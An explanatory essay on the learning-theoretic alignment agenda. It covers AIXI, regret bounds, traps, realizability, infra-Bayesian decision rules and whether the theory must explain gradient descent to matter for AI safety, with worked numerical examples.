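# Whether the learning-theoretic alignment agenda needs to explain gradient descent to matter for safety

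## The agenda, and the learning theory it rests on

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Vanessa Kosoy, who works at the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Haifa, described it in 2018 and leads it. Its aim is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards a goal. Kosoy hopes that researchers could use such a theory to prove that a given AI design will act as its users want, at least within a stated mathematical model.

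The strongest AI systems today are neural networks, which engineers train by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors. Nobody has yet derived the behaviour of such networks from the agenda's theory. Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether anyone has to before the theory is useful for safety. The disagreement depends on a few ideas from learning theory, mainly regret, learnability and realizability.

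Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compares proofs of alignment to security proofs in cryptography. A provably secure protocol does not protect someone whose password is their birthday, and a proof of alignment would likewise hold only as far as its assumptions hold in the machine engineers build. A proof would still help, because people could check a list of assumptions instead of trusting a chain of heuristic steps, any of which might hide an assumption of its own. Kosoy also doubts that experiments alone are enough, since without a theory it is hard to know whether a result at one scale or with one architecture will carry over to another. She argues more modestly that theory also improves informal reasoning, just as people who understand heat, work and entropy reason better about engines even when they calculate nothing.

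These reasons for wanting the theory are not evidence that it can be developed. In 2023, Kosoy called herself fairly optimistic but acknowledged that most of the work lay ahead. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still judged the known results of learning theory "likely insufficient to solve alignment".

### AIXI

The agenda starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, built by joining decision theory to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. The recipe is short. Take every environment that a computer program could generate. Give each one a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program, so that a world which takes 20 bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight of a world which takes 10. After each observation,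 revise the weights by Bayes' rule, and always act so as to maximise expected total reward under the current weights. In symbols, AIXI is the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi),$$

where $\mu$ runs over the computable environments, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, and $V_\mu(\pi)$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, using the quotation marks himself, and conceded that it is more a definition than an algorithm. A program can approach AIXI's choices in the limit but cannot compute them. Kosoy's first complaint starts from this uncomputability. Capping the running time of the programs in the sum makes the agent computable, but typically still far too slow to run. With some narrower priors, near-optimal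 behaviour takes only polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem). But these priors work only in worlds where every step can be undone, usually have no preference for simple hypotheses, and are too limited to describe anything like the real world.

Her other complaint would apply even with unlimited computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior, yet AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment. An agent could therefore have an excellent average reward over all computable worlds and still do badly in the one we live in. This matters for alignment because if an AI is supposed to learn human values from experience, its designers need to know that it will learn the values people actually have, and within a practical length of time. That requires guarantees that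 hold in each individual environment.

### Regret and learnability

Learning theorists state such guarantees in terms of regret. The set-up has an agent and an environment that take turns: the agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and so on for $N$ rounds, the horizon. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible action. An environment $\mu$ is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible observation. Every round carries a reward $r_t$, which depends on what happened in a way the agent knows. The regret of $\pi$ in $\mu$ is then the gap between the best achievable expected reward in $\mu$ and what $\pi$ achieves there:

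$$R_\mu(\pi,N)=\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\right].$$

The comparison is with someone who knew $\mu$ from the start. The agent does not know it. It has a hypothesis class $H$, the set of environments it might be in, and $H$ is learnable if there are policies $\pi_N$, one for each horizon, such that

$$\frac{R_\mu(\pi_N,N)}{N}\to 0 \quad\text{for every } \mu\in H.$$

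A regret bound is a stronger statement because it also gives a rate. It bounds $R_\mu(\pi,N)$ from above by an explicit function of $N$ that holds for every $\mu$ in the class. If the agent also has a prior $\zeta$, which gives each hypothesis a weight before any data arrive, its Bayesian regret is the weighted average $\sum_{\mu\in H}\zeta(\mu)R_\mu(\pi,N)$. A policy that minimises this average is Bayes-optimal.

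A simple example is a gambler choosing between two slot machines, A and B, where every pull wins or loses one point. In environment 1, A wins 60 per cent of the time and B wins 40 per cent; in environment 2, the odds are swapped. The better machine averages 0.2 points a pull and the worse one −0.2, so each pull of the worse machine adds 0.4 to the expected regret. Over $N$ pulls, a gambler who always chooses A has no regret in environment 1 and an expected regret of $0.4N$ in environment 2. With equal prior weights, the Bayesian regret is $0.2N$. The average regret per pull stays at 0.2 however long the game lasts, which means the gambler fails to learn.

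Suppose instead that the gambler pulls A 101 times, keeps A if it won more than half of those pulls, and otherwise switches to B permanently. The majority misleads about 2 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret is about 80 points in environment 1 and about 120 in environment 2, where the test pulls account for 40. This is much better, at roughly 0.01 a round, but it does not go to zero, because a 2 per cent chance of settling on the wrong machine adds 0.008 points of regret a round however long the game is. The test therefore has to get longer as the game does. With 1,001 test pulls in a game of a million rounds, the chance of choosing the wrong machine is negligible and the regret is at most about 400 points, or 0.0004 a round. Lengthening the test in this way can make the average regret as low as we like in both environments, so the class is learnable.

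Learning theorists call an environment of this form a bandit: the distribution of the observation depends only on the current action. There are better rules than a fixed test. One, known as UCB, adds to each machine's average so far a bonus that shrinks as the pulls of that machine accumulate, and then plays the machine with the highest total, so that neglected machines get another look. Kosoy (2024), in her thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, restates the standard guarantee for it. With $k$ machines and rewards between −1 and 1, the regret never exceeds

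$$8\sqrt{kN\ln N}+3k,$$

whatever the odds of the machines. For two machines and 100 rounds the ceiling is about 249, which is worthless, because even the worst possible play has a regret of at most 200. At 10,000 rounds it is about 3,440, or 0.34 a round, and at a million it is 0.04 a round. The ceiling sits far above the gambler's 120 points partly because it covers every pair of machines, not just two known possibilities. There is a floor as well. For any policy, some bandit exists in which its regret is at least $\sqrt{kN}/10$, so nobody will find a rule that escapes the square root.

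Bayesian agents can also do well by this standard. David Matolcsi states in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that if a countable class of environments is learnable and the prior gives every member nonzero weight, then Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. The main reason is that an environment with a prior weight of 0.01 contributes a hundredth of its regret to the Bayesian average, so its regret is at most a hundred times that average. If the average goes to zero, the regret in that environment does too.

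This theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI's class of environments is not learnable. AIXI does meet the other conditions, since it is Bayes-optimal, its class is countable, and its prior gives every computable environment some weight.

### Traps

Suppose two environments differ only in the consequences of the first move. In one, going left earns a point in every later round, and going right earns nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't tell them apart before its first move. If its policy goes left with probability $p$, its regret over $N$ rounds is $(1-p)N$ in the first environment and $pN$ in the second, and one of those is at least $N/2$. The average regret per round in the worse environment is therefore at least one half for any policy and any horizon, so the class containing both environments is not learnable. Matolcsi gives the same example with Heaven and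 Hell as the two destinations.

A trap is an action whose bad consequences cannot be reversed. The gambler could safely make 101 test pulls because a mistaken pull lost 0.4 points and had no later effect, whereas a mistaken test here loses all future reward. AIXI satisfies no regret bound over the class of all computable environments, because that class contains both of these environments and countless others like them. Where traps exist, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is also NP-hard (as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm), and Kosoy notes that this holds for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

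Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps. They consider only environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and they get good bounds for those, but real environments can have traps. Matolcsi calls the matter a big open question, and adds that neither the classical theory nor Kosoy's extension of it has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps. That is a serious concession for a safety programme, because the AI failures that worry alignment researchers most are the irreversible ones.

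### Realizability

Regret bounds also assume realizability, which means that the agent's environment is in $H$. A real agent cannot expect the real world to be in $H$, and the bounds do not apply if it isn't.

Part of the difficulty is that the world, which includes the agent's own hardware, is too large to model exactly. An agent has to predict and plan with its hypotheses, so each must require little enough computation for the agent to use. Another part is self-reference. If a hypothesis perfectly predicted the agent's own next action, the agent could look up the prediction and do the opposite. Other agents cause the same trouble, because if Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ever finishes.

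Kosoy and Pathak give a version of the problem for repeated games. Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class $H$, and each wants a strategy with low regret against everything in $H$. But such a strategy may not itself belong to $H$, in which case the opponent's assumption is false. Finding a broad and natural class that contains its own learner is called the grain of truth problem, and it remains open. AIXI has this problem too, despite its enormous hypothesis class. Its hypotheses are all computable but AIXI itself is not, so none of them describes a world that contains a second AIXI.

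A fair objection to the argument from size is that learning a hypothesis may not require the power to simulate it. A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's approach, gave an example. An unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all points are joined to each other, or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are intractable to compute in general, but a single query with $n$ points, every pair joined, shows which function it is, because the first returns $n$ and the second returns 1. A reply in the same discussion called such cases contrived, and said that an agent would need a class of hypotheses that its designers can write down without already knowing the world, that is feasible to learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. The reply seems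 right in practice, but it is a judgement of plausibility, and the commenter's example shows that complexity alone does not prove that a hypothesis is infeasible to learn.

Leaving the truth out of the class sometimes does very little harm. The same introduction describes an agent that believes it is watching independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias. It predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. If the flips in fact strictly alternate between heads and tails, the prediction settles at one half, which is wrong about the mechanism but about as good as the agent's hypotheses permit. The agent does worse if the flips come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After the four heads it gives heads a probability of two thirds, and eight tails follow. After those tails the probability has fallen to about 0.35,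 and sixteen heads follow. At the end of every block the agent favours the side that won't appear in the next block, which is twice as long, and more data never corrects this. Agents that act can do even worse, since a policy may have low regret throughout its class and still fail badly just outside it.

### Deciding with a set of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is the agenda's main response to this problem. A hypothesis in it is a set of probability distributions, where a Bayesian would have a single one. Formally the set must be closed and convex, and mathematicians call it a credal set. The agent judges each option by its worst expected result over the set, and takes the option whose worst result is best:

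$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\min_{P\in\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{b\sim P}\,[r(a,b)].$$

Here $\kappa$ is the credal set, $b$ the unknown state of the world and $r(a,b)$ the reward.

Suppose a ticket costs 35 dollars and pays 100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The agent knows only that the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.45, an interval Kosoy used to illustrate the idea on the podcast AXRP. A Bayesian has to settle on a single probability. If it picks the midpoint, 0.375, it values the ticket at 37.50 dollars and buys. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases of buying and refusing. Its expected gain from buying ranges from −5 dollars, if the probability of red is 0.3, to +10, if it is 0.45, while refusing always yields zero. It therefore refuses, and would pay at most 30 dollars for the ticket.

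For a ticket on black it would pay up to 55, because the worst case is now the other end of the interval. The two prices add up to 85, although one of the tickets is certain to pay 100. If offered both tickets together, the agent values the pair at exactly 100, since the uncertainty cancels. People often bet this way. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, which Kosoy's thesis uses, subjects value a bet on an urn of unknown composition below the same bet on a fifty-fifty urn, whichever colour they are offered. No single prior can reproduce that pattern. The decision rule is older than the agenda and has a long history in economics. Kosoy and Appel generalised it in order to join it to the theory of agents that learn by acting.

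Credal sets bear on realizability because a set can be true of the world without describing it completely. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an endless string of bits in which every second bit is zero and the rest follow no pattern the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign definite probabilities to the patternless bits, and will get them wrong. A credal set can contain every distribution that puts zeros in the right places, without constraining the other bits, so the agent can learn and exploit the regularity it can grasp.

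Regret has to change to match. In the bandit version, where a hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ to each action $x$, Kosoy and Pathak define regret over $T$ rounds as

$$R_T = T\,\max_{x}\min_{P\in h^{*}(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\right],$$

with $h^{*}$ the true hypothesis, $x_t$ the action in round $t$ and $y_t$ its outcome. The benchmark is what a fully informed agent could guarantee, and that may be far less than what it could in fact obtain. Go back to the ticket at 35 dollars and suppose that the interval is all there is to learn. An agent that refuses it every day for a year has zero regret by this measure, even if the true probability was 0.45 all along and each refusal threw away an expected 10 dollars. The measure asks less of the agent, which is how it can hold in more worlds. Matolcsi, having worked through the theory,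 found the general guarantees that one can currently prove for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", though he thought it plausible that the framework brings the problem closer to a solution.

### Gradient descent

The practice that produced today's AI grew up with none of this apparatus. A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training begins with random weights $w$ and a measure of error $L(w)$ on a body of data, for instance how badly the network predicts the next word of a text. One computes the direction in which a small change of the weights lowers the error fastest, takes a short step that way, and repeats:

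$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. With a single weight the arithmetic fits on a line. Let the network output $w$ times its input, and let the one training example have input 2 and target 6. At $w=1$ the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so a step with $\eta=0.05$ moves the weight to 1.8 and cuts the error to 5.76; further steps bring $w$ towards 3. Real networks do this with billions of weights, and they estimate the slope from a small random batch of data at each step, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

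This description specifies neither a hypothesis class nor a prior. The design of the network limits which functions its weights could compute, but that set is far larger than the set of functions training can be relied on to find, and nobody has stated a set of environments for which the trained network is supposed to be ready. Random starting weights amount to a distribution over functions, but gradient descent does not update that distribution by Bayes' rule. Many settings of the weights fit the same data, and training ends up at some of them rather than others. The method therefore has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer one fitting function to another, but no one wrote that preference down.

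There is no regret bound for the resulting agent. Gradient descent has proven bounds when the error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, but a deep network's error is not convex. Engineers instead rely on measurements, such as the error on held-out data. Low error there is good evidence about how the network will perform on similar data, but it doesn't limit how much the network may lose in an untested environment.

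Kosoy thinks trained networks may have the structure her theory describes. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she finds it plausible that deep learning already learns with what she calls a frugal universal prior, one that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough for the real world and is feasible to compute with. She presents this as a conjecture.

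## What it means to say the theory must explain gradient descent

As long as nobody has proved or refuted that conjecture, people who worry about today's AI have a simple reason to set the agenda aside. Written out, it is an argument with three premises:

1. The AI systems that could do great harm will be neural networks trained by gradient descent.
2. A theory bears on a system's safety only if something follows from it about what that system's training produces.
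3. Nothing of this kind follows from the learning-theoretic agenda.

The conclusion is that the agenda does not yet bear on the safety of the systems that could do great harm.

The first premise fits how the industry works now. According to *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, AI researchers once tried to develop a working theory of cognition, but most have given up and instead train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. Kosoy grants most of the third premise. In a 2023 interview with Will Petillo, she said that nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning works, though if others find one, she hopes to connect it to her own theory.

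Each of the agenda's three strategies concerns a different premise. Researchers who try to show that networks learn with a frugal universal prior are trying to make premise 3 false, and those who build new algorithms with proven guarantees are trying to make premise 1 false. Using the theory as a standard for judging agents, however engineers trained them, amounts to denying premise 2. Only this last strategy requires rejecting a premise today. Supporters of the other two can accept all three premises for now and treat the conclusion as describing unfinished work.

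### Whether gradient descent will still be the method

Premise 1 is a forecast, and its plausibility depends on how much time remains before AI can threaten humanity. Kosoy told Petillo that such AI was probably several decades away, and in 2025 she still thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained. That might be long enough for a different technology to replace the current one. She also said that year that she does not usually consider making language-model agents safer a viable route to aligned AI, and that researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about any route.

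Matolcsi, who spent three months studying infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy's mentorship, instead expects inscrutable training methods to produce transformative AI before anyone devises a method that people understand. He can easily imagine the field moving on from deep learning, but he thinks its replacement is unlikely to be much easier to understand. The amount of work left on the agenda counts in favour of his forecast. In a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that the agenda still had more open problems ready to work on than people to do the work.

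Part of Kosoy's case is a recommendation about what people should do, which can't refute a forecast of what they will do. In *AI alignment metastrategy*, she contrasts a "conservative" approach, which develops the theory first, with an "incrementalist" one, which works directly on opaque AI systems. She argues that the conservative approach does less damage if regulation fails, because someone who wants to misuse a theorem usually still has to turn it into a working system. She adds that people would have a better chance of foreseeing the risks if dangerous advances came only from solid theory. These are reasons to think that the theoretical work is relatively harmless, but they don't show that it will help with a network somebody else has already trained.

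### Four kinds of explanation

People who say that a theory must explain gradient descent could be asking for at least four things. A network with two weights is enough to tell them apart. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly.

One kind of explanation describes how the weights change during training. Here the squared error has the same slope for both weights, $2(w_1+w_2-2)$, so each step changes them by the same amount. If they start at zero and the step length is 0.1, they move to 0.4, then 0.64, and after $t$ steps each of them is

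$$1-0.6^{\,t}.$$

This formula is a complete account of the training dynamics.

Another kind describes which function training reaches when several fit the data. Training from zero ends with both weights at 1, although weights of 2 and 0 would fit just as well. On new data where the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the trained network outputs 1, while the alternative outputs 2. The general rule in this example is that gradient descent from zero finds the fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares. The result also depends on the starting point, since training that starts from weights of 1 and −1 ends at 2 and 0.

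An explanation could also give a prior whose posterior, the probabilities a Bayesian assigns to hypotheses after seeing the data, performs as the network does. Suppose a Bayesian's prior treats the two weights as independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. After seeing the training example, the Bayesian expects each weight to be 1, and so predicts the same output as the trained network for every input. This explanation involves no steps or slopes. Kosoy's conjecture calls for something of this type for real networks. The Bayesian and the network could instead match only in average performance, without giving the same answers. That would be a good explanation of why networks learn, but a poor basis for trusting one of them on a particular input, because two systems with the same average score can fail on different inputs.

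Finally, someone might want a certificate for one trained network. With both weights at 1, the output can't exceed 2 if neither input exceeds 1. Anyone who has the weights can check this, regardless of whether gradient descent found them or a person typed them in. But the certificate covers only that network, so engineers who retrain it need a new one.

For the networks that companies deploy, researchers have nothing comparable to the formula, the rule or the prior, and no certificate of the kind of behaviour that worries people. Kosoy told Petillo that theorists have results for some very simple cases, such as networks with two or three layers. She also pointed to theorems that rule out a general guarantee of success, because finding weights that fit the data perfectly can be intractable for every algorithm, including gradient descent, even when such weights exist. So an explanation of why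 training works has to describe the data as well as the procedure. The real world must have some regularity that makes it learnable, and Kosoy guesses that this has to do with the way things are made of parts.

Premise 2 does not require all four. A certificate would satisfy it without any account of training, but a formula for the weights would satisfy it only if someone could also work out which functions those weights compute. The objection therefore requires too much if "explain gradient descent" means following the weights step by step.

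### Proofs about every policy

"Matter" is ambiguous too. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she mostly stood by the philosophy in her 2018 post on the agenda. She again said she wanted a theory because it would allow proofs of safety, help people extrapolate from experiments, and supply better concepts. Premise 2 is more plausible for some of these uses than for others.

The claim that the theory must explain gradient descent holds for a proof that a particular system is safe, because checking whether the system meets the proof's assumptions requires knowing something about it. If a theorem begins "suppose the agent has low regret in every environment of this class", using it to prove that a trained network is safe requires showing that the network has low regret in all those environments.

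Impossibility results are different because they can apply to a trained network even if we know nothing about how engineers trained it. In the example with two environments that differ only in the consequences of the first move, every policy has a regret of at least $N/2$ in one of them. A trained network that chooses actions has a policy, so the result covers it. If this counts as a conclusion about what training produces, premise 3 is false. If it doesn't count, because the result would hold for any agent, then premise 2 is false, since the result plainly bears on safety. It means that no developer could keep a promise to build an agent that learns safely by trial and error in every environment.

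So the argument fails as stated, but its defenders can adopt a narrower version without losing much. The result about traps shows what no agent can achieve in general, but it doesn't help a developer decide which of two trained networks is safer to release. Most practical safety decisions are of that kind, and for them premise 2 still looks right.

### Extrapolating from experiments

Kosoy argues that theory helps with extrapolation because a trend can break without warning, and people who have only the trend line will find out too late. She compared AI to climate science in her interview with Petillo. Physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so scientists can make fairly solid predictions, with wide margins, about conditions nobody has observed. AI researchers, she said, are more like people who know that carbon dioxide and temperature have risen together but don't know why.

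The comparison is a good argument for having a theory, but it also supports premise 2. The physics is useful because it describes the actual atmosphere. A theory of ideal agents is useful in the same way only if trained networks resemble those agents or belong to a class of learners that its results cover. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for work on the networks themselves, specifically on how training dynamics and inductive biases shape generalisation. The concern is that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely when its inputs change or when an adversary picks the worst possible prompt.

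Kosoy describes one case in which a more general theory would help, though it depends on a theorem that is still only hoped for. Suppose theorists showed that most possible learning systems generalise wrongly in a certain way, and experimenters then saw real systems do the same. It would be much harder to dismiss the observation as a quirk that the next version will fix. The theory and the experiment would each make up for a weakness in the other, without a full account of gradient descent.

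Some critics think the whole approach is backwards. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* (2026), argues that researchers won't find anything deep without contact with the systems. He compares alignment to aviation safety, which has "no grand theory of why airplanes crash" and progresses by fixing one small problem after another.

Aviation helps Decker's case less than it seems to. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal failed. They needed contact with the system, but they also needed to understand stress and metal fatigue to know what to test for and to work out which other aircraft might be at risk. Decker could fairly reply that engineers already had that theory from working with metal, and that it is again a theory of the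 material the aircraft were made of. Kosoy's main objection to this way of working, which she gave to Petillo, is that trial and error will eventually fix the faults of today's chatbots but is no use against a failure that kills everyone.

### Concepts without a derivation

That leaves Kosoy's comparison with engines, where concepts such as heat and entropy help people who never do a calculation. Thermodynamics is a strong precedent for rejecting premise 2. Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that there is a limit to the share of heat an engine can turn into work, and in modern terms the limit is

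$$1-\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}},$$

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can convert at most 40 per cent. This holds for steam and petrol alike, and one can use it without knowing anything about pistons or combustion. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century before they had the theory, so a theory that arrives after the technology can still be valuable.

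The thermodynamic limit on engine efficiency is useful because it holds for every engine and depends on temperatures that an engineer can measure. The agenda's results about all policies are similarly general, but it is less clear that its concepts can be measured. Nobody knows how to determine a trained network's hypothesis class or prior. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that any behaviour is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly that behaviour, so saying that a system "has a goal" rules nothing out without some restriction on what counts as having one. She believes that a suitable restriction exists. Until someone has one that works on real systems, the concept of a goal will be much less useful to a safety researcher than temperature is to an engineer.

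Concepts can also help where no theorem applies, provided the parts of the theory have recognisable counterparts in practice. Kosoy's example is Q-learning, a method for learning how much future reward to expect from each action $a$ in each state $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent revises its estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

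Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 10, and the agent discounts the future by $\gamma=0.9$. The target is $1+0.9\times10=10$, and with $\alpha=0.5$ the estimate moves halfway there, to 7. If the agent keeps its estimates in a table, they provably converge to the right values, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

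Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, and the proof no longer applies. The estimates now share weights, so the change that raised the first estimate might also raise the next state's from 10 to 12, which moves the target to 11.8. The estimates and targets can keep raising each other without limit. Engineers reduce the problem by computing the targets from a frozen copy of the network, which they update only occasionally. The theory of the table helps explain why this might work, but doesn't prove that it will. Kosoy told Petillo that alignment might progress in a similar way, with rigorous arguments about toy algorithms and practical systems that resemble them. This is a weaker reply to premise 2 than using the theory as a standard, because a practical system may differ from the toy algorithm in a way that matters for safety.

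Matolcsi doubts that the concepts would help even this much. He accepts that the approach works in chess. Perfect play, which always picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome, never falls for the four-move checkmate that beginners learn, so one can predict that Garry Kasparov or the chess program AlphaZero won't either, without looking at a single neuron. But he doubts that understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decision-making would have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements, or helped Napoleon's schoolteacher raise a peaceful citizen. Matolcsi thinks the useful part of the theory would have been what everyone already knew, that Napoleon had goals and beliefs and usually acted on them. He expects the first dangerous AI to be, like Napoleon, a collection of heuristics too far from any ideal agent for the finer distinctions to matter.

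This argument is persuasive against using the agenda to predict what an individual system will do next, but weaker against other uses. Unlike a schoolteacher, who can't choose how a pupil's mind works, AI developers make choices about training, and vague talk of goals and beliefs may not settle which choice is better. Kosoy makes a broader case for the theory. She argues that any aspect of agency we fail to understand is a danger, because an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity and an AI with it is probably unaligned. In her view, human values are a small target, and anything unaccounted for is likely to make us miss. If she is right, we need to understand agency, but it doesn't follow that a theory of ideal agents explains the forms agency takes in trained networks.

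The discussion of Matolcsi's criticisms illustrates what the theory can currently offer. Part of it was about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a second box, containing a thousand, untouched. One commenter objected that infra-Bayesianism gets the right answer by giving impossible cases an infinite reward, so that the worst-case rule ignores them. Kosoy replied that newer versions don't need this device, and that the important question is what an agent can learn. Ordinary reinforcement learners, which learn from reward, can master the original problem when it is repeated but fail in some similar games. An infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches the best reward in those games, as long as the predictor's behaviour doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. She added that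 this result describes what an agent should achieve but doesn't provide an algorithm for achieving it.

People can also mistake a feature of the mathematics for a feature of agents. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory, defines an agent's goals in terms of which computations the universe runs, and doesn't allow any computation to have a negative value. Matolcsi points out that such an agent would accept eternal torment for others in exchange for an ice cream, since the ice cream is worth something and the torment counts as zero. Kosoy agrees that this is a serious problem. She tentatively answers that in a finite universe, resources used for torment aren't available for anything better, but Matolcsi finds this too weak to rely on. Whatever the solution, we shouldn't conclude from the formalism that capable agents can't regard anything as worse than nothing.

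In a 2025 discussion with Kosoy, another researcher suggested that if engineers borrowed infra-Bayesian ideas for language models without deriving anything, the result would probably be a change to the training objective that encourages a model to generalise cautiously. Few of the theorems would carry over, leaving a general pessimism under uncertainty. Kosoy declined to speculate publicly about such versions because she thought the information could be hazardous.

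## A prior that deep learning could be learning: what it would have to be

According to premise 3, there is no result about what training produces. One way to answer the objection is to supply one, which would require writing down a frugal universal prior and proving that gradient descent on a neural network learns the environments that the prior favours. Kosoy wants such a prior whether or not networks use it.

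### Four conditions

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets out what this prior has to do:

1. It gives more weight to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, a feasible computation finds a policy that is close to optimal if the hypothesis is true.
4. If there are no traps, a feasible algorithm learns the hypotheses with a good regret bound.

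Kosoy suggests reading "feasible" as polynomial time. The condition on learning is probably stronger than the condition on planning, since an agent that ends up close to the best policy in every environment must have a feasible way to find those policies. She adds that the agenda may need an infra-Bayesian version of the prior.

What makes a regret bound "good" is less obvious. Kosoy shows with an example that we can't expect regret to grow only moderately with the length of the environment's description, even though a short description leaves little to learn. An agent types bits at a locked terminal. Once it enters the right password, it earns a point a round. A wrong password sends it back to the beginning, so there are no traps. A 20-bit password adds only about 20 bits to the terminal's description, and anyone who knows it can get in with 20 keystrokes. But each wrong attempt rules out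 only one password, so the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or more than ten million keystrokes, and each further bit roughly doubles that.

A bound that covers such terminals must therefore allow for a factor of about $2^L$, where $L$ is the password's length in bits. The same factor applies to Bayesian agents, because their guarantee for an environment weakens proportionally as the environment's prior weight shrinks.

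### Why the known priors fail

AIXI's prior satisfies the first two conditions, at least if the world is computable, but it fails the other two. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy points out that the problem is with the individual hypotheses. Each is a program, and some programs take arbitrarily long to run or never stop. No algorithm can tell in general which programs never stop.

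Limiting the running time removes the endless programs, but leaves the cost of searching through the rest. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives the standard estimate for a solver that tries all programs. If some program $A$ of $\ell(A)$ bits solves a problem in time $T_A$, the universal solver needs at most

$$2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A.$$

The limit is 36 million years for a program that runs for one second and is 50 bits long, about as much information as six typed characters. The paper's remedy, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to learn from experience. A solver that has solved similar problems can reuse parts of those solutions, so new solutions take fewer bits to describe, and each bit saved halves the limit. In effect, the solver replaces a prior that suits every possible world equally with one that suits the world it has experienced.

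Small Markov decision processes have the opposite fault. A Markov decision process is an environment whose next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action. If there are ten states and two actions, and each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, there are $10^{20}$ possible environments. But a table with only 20 entries describes any one of them, and an agent that can get from every state to every other can fill in the table by trying each action once in each state. So a huge number of hypotheses doesn't by itself prevent learning if they have a structure the learner can use.

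The table grows with the number of states. A world of 20 objects that can each be in ten conditions has $10^{20}$ states, too many for any computer to store the table, let alone plan with it. If the objects didn't affect one another, and each contributed its own reward, an agent could plan for them one at a time with 20 tables of ten rows. Real objects do affect one another, but usually only a few at a time. Kosoy wants a language for hypotheses that can express this structure and still allow quick planning. In 2023 she listed three starting points for such a language, all unfinished.

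### The conjecture about transformers

Kosoy's alternative to inventing the language is to find it in machines that already work. She conjectures that deep learning algorithms, such as those for transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), already learn with the frugal universal prior. If she is right, a rigorous theory of deep learning, especially of its inductive biases, would reveal what the prior is, and the prior would in turn explain the networks. This is the second of the research directions in her overview.

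Kosoy argues for the conjecture most fully in the interview. She starts from the theorems about intractable learning, which imply that real data must have some property that makes them learnable. The property can't be peculiar to text, audio or images, because networks succeed on all three. She infers that it probably has a simple mathematical description, though nobody has yet written one down.

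*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reaches a similar view. It argues that a single type of model can do well in many fields because real datasets share much low-complexity structure with one another and with the models. Real datasets are therefore far from a random sample of conceivable data. This answers a common argument that each field needs its own specially designed method because "no free lunch" theorems imply that no learner beats another on average over all conceivable data.

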